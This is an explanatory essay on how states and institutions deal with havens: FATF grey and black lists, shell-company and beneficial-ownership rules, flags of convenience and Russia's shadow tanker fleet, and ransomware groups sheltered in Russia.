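The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, while Daniel Kinahan was living in Dubai. Its action plan required it to show that it was working more closely with foreign investigators. Kinahan stayed free for another two years after the UAE left the list, but Ireland had not yet charged him, so this is weak evidence that the UAE's reforms were nominal.

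The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions in June. In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which left 18. Côte d'Ivoire had been on the list for two years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four. Vietnam stayed on the list, and the FATF warned it about the slow pace of its reforms, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

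Eleven of the 15 jurisdictions first listed in 2000 were well-known offshore centres, such as the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama. Of the 18 left on the list after October 2026, only the British Virgin Islands is one. Most of the others are poor or have recently been at war. Offshore centres had good reason to comply because they depend on foreign banks, and their competent governments had the means to do it.

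### Three countries with little left to lose

North Korea, Iran and Myanmar are the only countries on the FATF's black list. *International cooperation*, a page by the Finnish financial regulator FIN-FSA, sets out what the FATF said about each in October 2026.

North Korea faces the strictest measures. The FATF asks other countries to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close their branches and limit financial dealings with North Koreans. But United Nations sanctions had already cut the country off from most legal trade and finance, so the listing adds little. The government also wants nuclear weapons more than foreign investment, and it can earn money in other ways, including by stealing crypto-assets. The FATF is worried that North Korea's connections with the international financial system have recently grown, which suggests that not every country applies the measures.

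Iran has more to gain from compliance. It agreed to an action plan in 2016, and the FATF suspended its countermeasures until 2020. Iran has since ratified the two main treaties on organised crime and terrorist financing, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. The FATF says Iran has still not dealt with most of the plan. One long-standing obstacle is Iran's legal exception for groups that fight foreign occupation. Removing it would conflict with Iran's support for armed groups such as Hezbollah.

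The FATF has offered to consider suspending its countermeasures if Iran ratifies and properly implements both treaties. But even full compliance might bring Iran few new customers, because American sanctions would still keep most international banks away. Iran would therefore have to give up a foreign policy aim for a small financial reward.

Myanmar's military government is fighting a civil war and doesn't control all of its territory. Criminal groups run large online fraud operations in the country, some in areas held by militias, and in October the FATF renewed its demand for action against these operations. So the state is partly unable and partly unwilling to comply. The Hong Kong Security Bureau (2025) passed on a warning that the FATF would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by February 2026. Eight months after that date, Myanmar still faced only stricter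 checks. The FATF may have hesitated because countermeasures would also hit aid and the money migrants send home, both of which it has asked countries to protect.

The FATF has suspended Russia's membership, Ukraine has repeatedly asked it to blacklist Russia, and ransomware gangs use Russian crypto exchanges, but Russia is on neither list. The FATF decides by consensus, so a few large members can prevent a listing.

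### Testing the rules with thousands of emails

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms that set up companies obey the FATF's rules. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Under the FATF's standards, a firm should have asked for proof of identity, such as a certified copy of a passport.

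The standard email came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. The researchers changed one detail at a time and assigned the versions to firms at random, so any difference in the replies came from the changed detail. In some versions, the customer worked on government contracts in a country known for corruption. In others, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions cited the FATF's rules, mentioned the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality.

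Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for adequate identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any. Firms answered the apparent terrorist less often, but the risk of corruption made little difference. Citing the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the customer offered to pay more, firms demanded certified documents far less often.

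Firms in the classic tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich OECD countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones. Launderers would therefore often have found it easiest to get an anonymous company in a country that helped write the FATF's standards.

The first blacklist is a plausible reason for this. Havens had been under pressure since 2000 to license the firms that form companies and to inspect those firms' files. American states let almost anyone form a company without asking who owned it, and no foreign bank could realistically stop dealing with the United States over that. The experiment cannot prove this explanation, since havens differ from rich countries in other ways. For example, they may have fewer and larger firms, which are easier to inspect.

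The researchers did not buy the companies, so a firm that was careless in its first email might have asked for a passport later. An anonymous company is of little use without a bank account, and a bank should do its own checks before opening one. Unlike a ranking based only on laws, the results still separate the quality of a country's laws from how its firms behave.

### Company registers and the American retreat

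Many governments have since tried to collect owners' names themselves. Previously, investigators had to find a firm or bank that dealt with a company and ask who owned the company. A central register lets them look up the owner directly, and in 2022 the FATF began requiring countries to have either a register or an equally effective alternative.

Britain opened a public register of company owners in 2016 but did not check what companies entered. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that it listed more than 4,000 owners under the age of two. Britain began to make identity checks compulsory only in November 2025. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that giving the general public access to such registers violated the right to privacy, so several countries closed theirs to ordinary users.

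The United States adopted ownership reporting late and has now largely abandoned it. The FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) praised US investigators but found serious gaps in their access to ownership information. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Reporting began in January 2024, and about 15 million domestic companies had filed by March 2025, when FinCEN exempted all domestic companies.

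The exemption covers more than 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a study by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they can leave out American owners. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and plans to delete the information it holds on Americans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* that the change would relieve millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

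The GAO was less sure, because American shell companies have helped launder money from drugs, cybercrime and fraud. State records often name a company's managers rather than the people who control it. The GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the resulting gap, but the Treasury rejected the recommendation. In October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the law, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

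The FATF's grades have followed these changes. In 2024, while the law was in force, the FATF raised its rating of the United States on company ownership by two levels (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The FATF published a new evaluation on 1 December 2026, which Pycraft (2026) describes in *FATF US evaluation 2026*.

| Year | American rules on company ownership | FATF's grade for the rules | FATF's grade for results |
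|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No national register | Non-compliant | Low |
| 2024 | Most companies must report | Largely compliant | Not reassessed |
| 2026 | Only foreign companies must report | Partially compliant | Low |

The FATF estimated that about 11,700 foreign companies a year would now have to report, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover. The FATF gave the United States three years to act on its main recommendations, including ending the exemption for American owners.

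The United States will report on its progress to the FATF but has not been put on the grey list. Favouritism may be a reason, but the country's grades could also explain it. The FATF rated its results high or substantial in nine of the 11 areas, so it would not have come close to a listing under the previous round's thresholds. Those thresholds are based on a country's total failings, so good policing can make up for anonymous companies. But a launderer in another country may need only an anonymous company from the United States, and American police may never hear of him.

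Blacklisting the United States might not have achieved much anyway. Banks punish a small country by closing accounts that earn them little, but they cannot do this to the United States because it controls dollar payments. For the same reason, other governments have been unable to make it share more bank account data.

### What the rules cost

Banks spend heavily on these checks, but criminals still launder most of their money. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a report by a coalition of public authorities, banks and campaigners, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that governments seized or froze around 0.2 percent of it. Ronald Pol calculated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*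 (2020) that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered from criminals.

These figures are rough, and confiscation is an incomplete measure of the rules' success. If a corrupt official decides not to steal because he could not hide the money, there is nothing to confiscate. Investigators also use bank reports to solve other crimes. But the GCFFC concedes that nobody has measured how much crime the rules prevent, so it is hard to check this defence of them.

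The harm to poor countries is easier to see. Critics use the term de-risking for banks' avoidance of whole countries or groups of customers because checking them is unprofitable. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of firms that many Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families. Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. The decline was largest in countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money. Low profits and sanctions also contributed, so the FATF's lists do not explain the whole decline.

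People who lose their bank or money-transfer firm may turn to cash or unlicensed dealers, which are harder to monitor. The rules would then cover fewer transactions.

The FATF answers that its standards do not call for cutting off entire classes of customers. It tells countries to match their checks to the risk and to protect aid and money sent home by migrants. In June 2026 it also changed its rules on sanctions so that they do not block humanitarian assistance, and admitted a network of regulators from 83 developing economies as an observer (FATF, 2026). These steps may help, but a bank that loses $50,000 a year on an account still has a reason to close it. Subsidising the checks or protecting banks that carry them out properly would address that incentive more directly.

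Critics also accuse the FATF of bias, because the grey list consists largely of poor countries, which have little say in the FATF's decisions. In 2024 it changed its criteria to concentrate on members, rich countries and places with large financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries two years instead of one to improve before a possible listing. In February 2026 the FATF (2026) agreed to give its regional bodies a greater say. The 2024 criteria apply to evaluations that have only recently begun, so Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen were still on the list in October. A fairer list would probably also be more effective, since more launderers can use a large financial centre than a poor country with few banks.

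### Crypto-asset firms with no fixed home

A crypto exchange might register in one country, keep its staff in another and serve customers in a hundred more through an app. If a regulator objects, the exchange can register elsewhere without losing its customers. Havens can host almost any number of such firms.

In March 2026 the FATF published a report on offshore firms of this kind, *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)*. It found that gaps in supervision help criminals carry out large-scale fraud, money laundering and terrorist financing. *FATF Report on Understanding and Mitigating the Risks*, a notice from Malta's financial intelligence unit (FIAU), adds that criminals can exploit differences in how countries regulate these firms.

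The FATF requires a country to license or register the crypto firms created there. It also allows a country to demand a licence from foreign firms that serve its residents, which it can do without the haven's cooperation. India used this power in December 2023, when its financial intelligence unit accused nine offshore exchanges of operating illegally and asked the government to block their websites. Apple removed several of their apps from its Indian store the following month. Binance, the largest of them, registered in India in 2024 and paid a fine of about $2.25 million.

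India could do this because the exchanges needed access to Indian customers, and it could block that access through the app store. The method works less well against small exchanges that change names, or customers who hide their location. It also requires a company to pursue, but people can hold crypto-assets in wallets they control and pay each other directly. They can also trade through decentralised platforms, programs that run on many computers and may have no owner to license. In June 2026 the FATF approved a separate report on the regulatory problems these platforms create.

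## Flags of convenience, port inspections and false flags

Shipowners could change jurisdiction on paper long before crypto exchanges could. In the 1920s, American owners moved passenger ships to the Panamanian register to keep serving alcohol during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American ships used the same flag to carry supplies to Europe through waters closed to US-flagged vessels. Both examples come from *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI.

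### What a flag gives a ship

No state owns the high seas, so international law places each ship under the law of one state, known as the flag state. Liberian law applies on a Liberian-registered tanker in the middle of the Atlantic, even if the owner is Greek and the crew is Filipino. Other states normally may not stop or board it there. The tanker's nationality also gives it the right to pass through other countries' coastal waters.

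A flag state has to control the ships that fly its flag. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 requires it to keep a register, have its ships surveyed regularly, make sure their officers are qualified and investigate serious accidents. Most flag states leave the surveys to classification societies, private organisations that check a ship's hull and machinery.

UNCLOS also requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the flag state, but does not define it. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, traces the phrase to United Nations lawyers in the 1950s, who worried that small states could not control foreign-owned fleets. One proposal was to require majority ownership in the flag state. National practice varied too much for agreement, so the lawyers left the phrase undefined. Their draft said that other states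 could consider the link when deciding whether to recognise a ship's nationality, but governments deleted those words in 1958. A 1986 treaty that would have defined the link never came into force.

In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea left little force in the requirement that a ship have a genuine link to its flag state. Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that was selling fuel to fishing boats off its coast under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the flag because Saint Vincent had no authority over the ship's owner or operator. The tribunal held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor control may report the matter to the flag state, but this achieves little if the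 flag state is unwilling to act.

### What open registries sell

An open registry is a ship register that accepts foreign owners, and its flag is often called a flag of convenience. Open registries offer low fees, light taxes and freedom to hire crews from almost anywhere. They usually charge by the size of the ship instead of taxing its profits, and many let the beneficial owner hide behind a shell company.

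More than 70 percent of the world's merchant tonnage is now in open registries. At the start of 2024, Liberia had about 17 percent of the total, Panama about 16 percent and the Marshall Islands about 13 percent. American companies run the Liberian and Marshallese registers from offices in Virginia.

The income is small relative to the size of the fleets. In the late 2010s the Marshall Islands government received less than $10 million a year from its register. That sum is still useful to a country of about 40,000 people, and this fits Slemrod and Wilson's argument about small states.

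A small country can run a large register well. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that it no longer needs consulates and a navy to supervise its ships, because it can rely on offices in a few major ports, reputable classification societies and the power to expel bad ships. He therefore thinks a flag state's willingness to control its fleet matters more than its ability, since even the Marshall Islands has the ability.

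### Ports that inspect other countries' ships

A state that may not board a ship at sea can still inspect it in port, because ports are part of the state's territory. The state can also set conditions for entry. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed a memorandum in Paris in which each promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports and to share the results. Eight other regional agreements now follow the same model, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

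This system is called port state control. To keep owners from escaping it by registering in a country outside the safety treaties, the main treaties forbid ports to treat ships from such countries more favourably than others. An inspector in Rotterdam applies the same standards to a ship whether or not its flag state signed the treaty on pollution. Like the minimum tax, this rule works without the haven's consent.

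Inspectors first check the ship's certificates and general condition, and look more closely if they find something wrong. If the ship is unsafe, they detain it until the owner makes repairs. If a ship earns $30,000 a day, a five-day detention costs the owner $150,000, which could easily be more than a cheap flag saves in a year.

The Paris authorities choose which ships to inspect by scoring their risk. Under the rules they introduced in 2011, an oil tanker gets 2 points for its type and 1 more if it is over 12 years old. A flag with one of the worst records adds another 2. Five points make the ship high-risk, so it faces an inspection every five or six months. With a good flag and nothing else counting against it, the same tanker has 3 points and faces an inspection every 10 to 12 months.

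Flags get their own grades from the share of their ships that inspectors detain. The traditional formula starts from a tolerable detention rate of 7 percent and adds a margin for bad luck. If inspectors check a flag's ships *N* times in three years, the flag goes on the black list when detentions exceed

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.0651*N*).

A flag goes on the white list if its detentions fall below 0.07*N* minus the same margin, and on the grey list if they are in between. A flag with 100 inspections is blacklisted at 12 detentions, or 12 percent. A flag with 1,000 inspections is blacklisted at 84, or 8.4 percent, because chance is a less plausible explanation for a high detention rate over more inspections. If inspectors detain a ship under a blacklisted flag more than twice in three years, the ship can lose access to every port in the region for at least three months.

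Insurers and classification societies add to the pressure. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have proof of insurance against spills to enter most of the world's ports. About a dozen mutual insurers, mostly based in Europe, cover roughly 90 percent of ocean-going tonnage, and they generally expect ships to be certified by a recognised classification society.

Some large open registries now do well under this system. Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas have been on the Paris white list for years, and Malta, which was on the black list in the early 2000s, later reached the white list. Panama, however, fell from the white list to the grey list in 2023. Across all flags, inspectors in the Paris region have detained ships in about 4 percent of inspections in recent years.

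Shipping has also become much safer. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s. Better navigation and ship design explain part of the decline. Losses fell even as open registries grew, so governments did not have to close them to make shipping safer.

### What ports cannot reach

Inspectors see a ship only in port. At sea, a crew can dump oily waste or switch off the transponder that broadcasts the ship's position. In November 2026 the head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, complained of ships in the Strait of Hormuz hiding their identification numbers or sailing under false flags. He could only urge governments to act, as Ship & Bunker's *IMO Urges Member States to Crack Down on False-Flag Ships* (2026) reported.

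Some ships also avoid strict ports. A tanker can load Russian crude in the Baltic, pass through the Danish straits and the English Channel, and unload in India without entering a European port. It can also transfer its cargo to another tanker at sea. Indian and Chinese port inspectors check ships for safety but do not enforce Western sanctions. The Paris authorities do not grade a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years, so a registry whose ships stay away from Europe may avoid a bad grade.

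### A fleet for sanctioned oil

Old tankers with hidden owners have carried sanctioned oil for Iran and North Korea for 15 to 20 years. This shadow fleet grew quickly after December 2022, when the G7 began to enforce a price cap on Russian crude. Companies in G7 countries could ship and insure the oil only if it sold below the cap. The cap relied on Russia's need for Western shipping and insurance, so it weakened as Russia built up a fleet that used neither. That fleet reportedly cost $14 billion, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*.

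Estimates of the shadow fleet's size range from about 600 tankers to more than 1,900 ships because analysts define it differently. According to the *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, the fleet carried about 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels of crude and oil products that Russia exported by sea each day in October 2026. Of the shadow tankers in use that month, 93 percent were more than 15 years old.

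These ships still needed flags, and governments pressed registries to expel them. Panama has removed more than 650 vessels since 2019. But an expelled ship can often get a new flag within days, a practice known as flag-hopping. When Liberia struck off tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, a Russian state company, Gabon quickly registered them. A private company in the UAE, Intershipping Services, ran Gabon's register, which was the world's fastest-growing by 2024. Registries do not have to warn each other about the ships they expel, and only 13 belong to the main scheme for sharing this information.

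In *Flags of Deceit*, Mikael Brunila measured these moves among 797 sanctioned ships by comparing each ship's earlier flags with its flag in February 2026. A ship with three earlier flags counts as a third of a move from each, so the totals in the table are weighted and rounded.

| Flag | Moves in | Moves out |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | 1 | 50 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Panama | 157 | 57 |
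| Gambia | 12 | 12 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Russia | 80 | 4 |

Ships left established registries for weaker ones and for Russia, which is consistent with displacement but does not prove that expulsion caused every move. Many owners sold old tankers to buyers, who would have picked another flag anyway. The data also do not show the order of a ship's earlier flags. Panama's large inflow may partly reflect old entries, since the records often list more than one current flag for the same ship.

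### Flags that no country granted

An owner who cannot find a willing registry can use a fake one. Fraudulent operators set up convincing websites, pose as officials and issue forged certificates, as the IMO describes in The Maritime Executive's *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). Other owners claim a real flag without permission.

Some ships falsely claim the flags of countries that have no international ship register. The Institute for Security Studies' *African ship registries* reports that several ships claimed to be from Eswatini, which has no coast or registry and is not a member of the IMO. Malawi recorded eight cases of false flagging before telling the IMO that it does not register foreign ships. The tanker *Range Vale* falsely claimed Zimbabwe's flag, and after Zimbabwe reported the fraud, the ship continued operating under Sierra Leone's flag.

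The maritime data company Windward had identified 22 fraudulent registries by mid-2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). One of the most popular uses the name of the Netherlands Antilles, a territory dissolved in 2010. In 2025 somebody advertised a registry for the uninhabited Matthew Island.

The IMO listed 587 falsely flagged ships in November 2026, up from 470 at the end of 2025. It updates the list when it receives reports of false flags, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). The total therefore depends on who reports, and almost 40 states have reported misuse of their flags. The total leaves out frauds that nobody has noticed, and it can rise just because governments have started to check. Windward counted 550 ships on the list at the end of March,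 but the IMO's legal committee cited 529 in April, possibly because its figure was from an earlier date.

Commercial counts differ because they measure other things. The data company Kpler found 354 ships at risk of using false flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026). Iran's trade accounts for much of the problem. Windward estimated in mid-2026 that about 430 tankers were active in the Iranian trade and that 62 percent of them, roughly 270, were falsely flagged. False flags have become less common in the Russian trade, largely because they made ships easier to stop.

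### When a navy may board

A ship that flies a false flag has no nationality, so no flag state can object when a foreign navy stops it. Article 110 of UNCLOS lets a warship board a foreign ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the ship is stateless. A ship that switches between two flags for convenience can also be treated as stateless. In January 2026, 14 European governments warned tankers in the Baltic and North Seas that they would treat ships without a single valid flag and proper safety and insurance papers as stateless (European Pravda's *Group of European states issues joint warning to Russia's shadow fleet* (2026)).

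The table shows four cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Ship | Who stopped it | Flag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiwala*, April 2025 | Estonia | Claimed Djibouti, which had no record of it | Estonia detained it as stateless |
| *Bella 1*, January 2026 | United States, with British support | Claimed Russia while the US Coast Guard was chasing it | American forces boarded it |
| *Smyrtos*, June 2026 | Britain | Cameroon | Still at anchor off England in December |
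| *Soufia 1*, December 2026 | EU naval force | No valid flag | Allowed to sail on |

The *Soufia 1* case shows how little the right to board can achieve. Spanish sailors from an EU operation boarded the empty tanker in the Arabian Sea, photographed its papers and confirmed it had no nationality, then let it go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allows a navy to check a ship's nationality but does not automatically allow it to seize the ship for breaking sanctions.

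Lawyers disagree about when a state may enforce its laws against a stateless ship. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho takes the broad view that any state may do so, because no other state has the right to object. On the narrower view, the state needs a further connection, such as an offence in its own waters. UNCLOS gives the narrower view some support, because it expressly allows any state to seize a pirate ship but has no similar rule for stateless ships. Even on the broad view, the ship must have broken one of the state's laws. EU sanctions mainly bind people and companies in the EU or under its jurisdiction, so a foreign crew in the Arabian Sea may not have broken any rule that a European court could apply.

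The tanker *Bella 1* raised another dispute when it took the name *Marinera* and a Russian registration in the mid-Atlantic. UNCLOS forbids a ship to change flags during a voyage unless it has really changed owners or registers. Russia could argue that the ship had changed registers. The United States and Britain maintained that a ship could not gain Russian protection during a pursuit. If they were wrong, any stateless tanker could protect itself by filing registration papers when a warship appeared.

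A government that seizes a ship also has to look after it. Royal Marines boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel on 14 June. In early December it was still anchored in Weymouth Bay with more than 113,000 tonnes of crude on board (Schuler 2026, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*). The government had set no date for removing the ship and had not said who would pay to unload the oil. By 11 November, Britain had not intercepted any other tanker under its new boarding powers.

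Other European countries have been more active. By late June 2026, they and Britain had seized nine suspected shadow tankers that year, of which France had seized four (Gulf Daily News (2026)). By December the total was more than a dozen. Russia has responded by sending warships to escort some tankers. In 2025 it sent a fighter jet to protect the tanker *Jaguar* and detained a Greek-owned tanker that had just left an Estonian port.

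### The move to the Russian flag

As boardings made false flags riskier, many owners switched to the Russian flag. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 ships joined the Russian register, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. Governments had already sanctioned 87 percent of them, and 56 percent had flown at least one false flag between being sanctioned and joining the register.

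After the EU and Britain sanctioned Intershipping Services in July 2025, the Comoros and Gambian registers lost most of their shadow tankers within months of their peaks. By June 2026, 41 of the sanctioned ships that the Comoros had held at its peak were flying the Russian flag, as were 31 of Gambia's. The number of Russian shadow ships under false flags fell by 56, from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026. About 60 of the ships that joined the Russian register had used a false flag on the way. These two figures do not cover exactly the same ships or months, but they suggest that false flags declined mainly because ships moved to the Russian register, rather than because they were retired.

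Small registries also still accept tankers that carry Russian oil. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea, including 20 that previously flew the flag of Cameroon or Sierra Leone. Twelve have already switched to another flag, mostly Russia's. Windward lists Equatorial Guinea among the names that fraudulent registries began using in early 2026, so some of the 41 may never have been validly registered there.

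A Russian flag protects a tanker because boarding it without Russia's consent could cause a confrontation with a nuclear power. But the flag also makes Russia legally responsible for the ship. Previously, Russia could deny any connection with an old tanker that belonged to a shell company and flew Gabon's flag. In March 2026, the Russian-flagged gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* exploded in the Mediterranean with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board and drifted for more than a month. Russia should have acted as the flag state, but it sent no salvage operation, so Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with the wreck.

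RUSI thought these drawbacks would stop Russia from registering most of the fleet. Russia cares about its standing at the IMO, where it lobbied hard for a council seat in 2025, and new registrations had fallen from 25 in December 2025 to three in June 2026. But between the start of July and early October, Russia registered 86 more ships, all linked to the shadow fleet, according to Lloyd's List Intelligence figures in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). By October, Russian-flagged ships were making 44 percent of the shadow fleet's shipments, compared with 19 percent for ships flagged to Sierra Leone. Russia has still not registered the whole fleet, but it appears willing to accept much more responsibility for it than RUSI expected.

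This pressure has had some effect. The British government says about 200 shadow ships have stopped trading or had to anchor because of sanctions, and tankers on its list loaded 28 percent less oil in the following year. Yet sanctioned tankers carried 69 percent of Russia's seaborne crude in October 2026, and the shadow fleet's total exports were 8 percent higher than a year earlier. Individual ships became less useful, but others replaced them. The campaign has probably raised Russia's costs much more than it has reduced the volume of oil escaping sanctions.

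Russia gains from the oil sales that its flag protects and, unlike the last haven in the tax models, does not need the fees. Buying out or sanctioning the small registries cannot remove Russia's motive for offering its flag.

### Proposals for reform

RUSI wants the FATF to examine ship registries when it evaluates countries. A government that registers tankers without checking their owners could then end up on the grey list. Cameroon, which was on the list when RUSI wrote, might have had to reform its register to be removed. This would give poor flag states a stronger reason to act than diplomatic complaints do. But the FATF's rules cover only United Nations sanctions, which apply to Iran and North Korea and not to Russian oil. RUSI expects better checks to catch Russian tankers as well, since the same registries serve all three countries. The FATF could do little about fraudulent registries,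 however, because the countries they claim to represent have no register to reform.

The EU and Britain could act more quickly by publishing a list of high-risk registries. Banks and insurers could then refuse ships with those flags, much as they avoid countries on money-laundering lists. This would hurt registries that also want respectable customers. It would have less effect on Russian-flagged tankers, which seldom use Western banks or insurers. In October 2026, 42 percent of the shadow tankers carrying Russian oil had Russian insurance.

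Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes changing how states apply the law of the sea. If a flag state deliberately shelters dangerous or illegal shipping, he argues, other states should be able to disregard its exclusive authority over those ships. The ships would keep their nationality, but states whose rights they threaten could act against them. This would cover validly registered tankers, which Article 110 does not. Proving that a government is unwilling to control its ships would be difficult, and he accepts that other states might still have to contact it first. Russia or Iran could also abuse the argument to stop a Liberian tanker.

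At a conference in Paris on 4 December 2026, governments promised more boardings, inspections and insurance checks under existing law but created no new power to seize ships, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers* names 17 signatories in addition to the EU and the two hosts, France and Britain. Greece, Malta and Cyprus, the EU's main shipping states, are not on the list, but this does not prove that they object. Sweden and Finland are also missing, and both have detained shadow tankers.

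Greece and Malta's opposition to a stronger measure is better documented. In early 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the price cap with a complete ban on European shipping services for Russian oil. Both countries resisted, and the EU put the ban on hold until the G7 could agree on it. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, reports that Greek-owned tankers carried 35 percent of Russian oil shipments that January. Malta has an interest as a flag state because 118 Greek-owned tankers are on its register. A newer sanctions package would ban ships with Russian insurance, but it needs the consent of all 27 EU members.

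Greece and Malta are reportedly worried that a ban would shift business to shipowners outside the EU without cutting Russian exports enough to justify the cost. They would be right if the shadow fleet had enough spare tankers to carry the extra oil, because the ban would then only move the trade. Otherwise, Russian exports would fall, at least until Russia bought more ships. Greek owners have helped to expand the shadow fleet by selling dozens of old tankers into it since 2022.

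## Ransomware groups sheltered by states

Russian territory protects ransomware operators from foreign police much as the Russian flag protects tankers from foreign navies. But the operators also need victims who can pay, servers, and someone to convert cryptocurrency into money they can spend, and much of this is outside Russia. Other governments can seldom arrest the operators, so they have concentrated on those parts of the business.

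### Who does what

Several criminal businesses usually take part in one attack. Developers write the ransomware and run its supporting websites. They lend both to other criminals, called affiliates, in return for a share of each ransom. An affiliate gets into a company's network, often by buying access from a broker, then copies the company's files and may also lock them. The gang negotiates with the company in a private chat. If the company refuses to pay, the gang usually names it on a public "leak site" and publishes the stolen files.

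American prosecutors say the leader of LockBit, once the largest of these groups, kept 20 percent of each ransom and left 80 percent to the affiliate. Coveware, an incident response firm, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that the median payment in the cases it handled was $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026. LockBit's split would give the leader $80,000 of that and the affiliate $320,000. The affiliate can spend very little to earn that share. *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, published by The Record, reports that the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

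Victims pay in cryptocurrency. Bitcoin payments appear in a public ledger, so investigators can follow a ransom from one account to the next, but the ledger does not include the owners' names. The gang has to find an exchange or money changer to buy the coins. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes specialised networks that sell laundering as a service. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency that criminals of all kinds laundered in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

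| Part of the business | Need for a haven | What other states can do without the haven's help |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and leaders | High, because police may learn their names | Name and sanction them, arrest them if they travel |
| Affiliates | Lower, and many live elsewhere | Arrest and extradite them from other countries |
| Servers and leak sites | Moderate, because they can move quickly | Seize those in cooperating countries, sanction the hosting companies |
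| Ransom payment | None, because the victim is usually in a cooperating country | Require victims to report payments, or ban them |
| Conversion to cash | High for large sums | Sanction exchanges, freeze coins |

### What Russia provides

Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Many other countries also refuse to extradite their citizens, but are then expected to prosecute them at home. Russia is a haven because it seldom prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, even though its criminal code covers hacking and malicious software.

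The gangs are careful to keep this protection. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) reproduces a list of keyboard languages that one malicious program checked for on each computer. The program shut down if it found Russian, Kazakh, Armenian or any of more than a dozen others. Nershi and Grossman also note that the gangs have a supply of recruits because universities in the former Soviet Union train many good programmers who then find few well-paid technical jobs.

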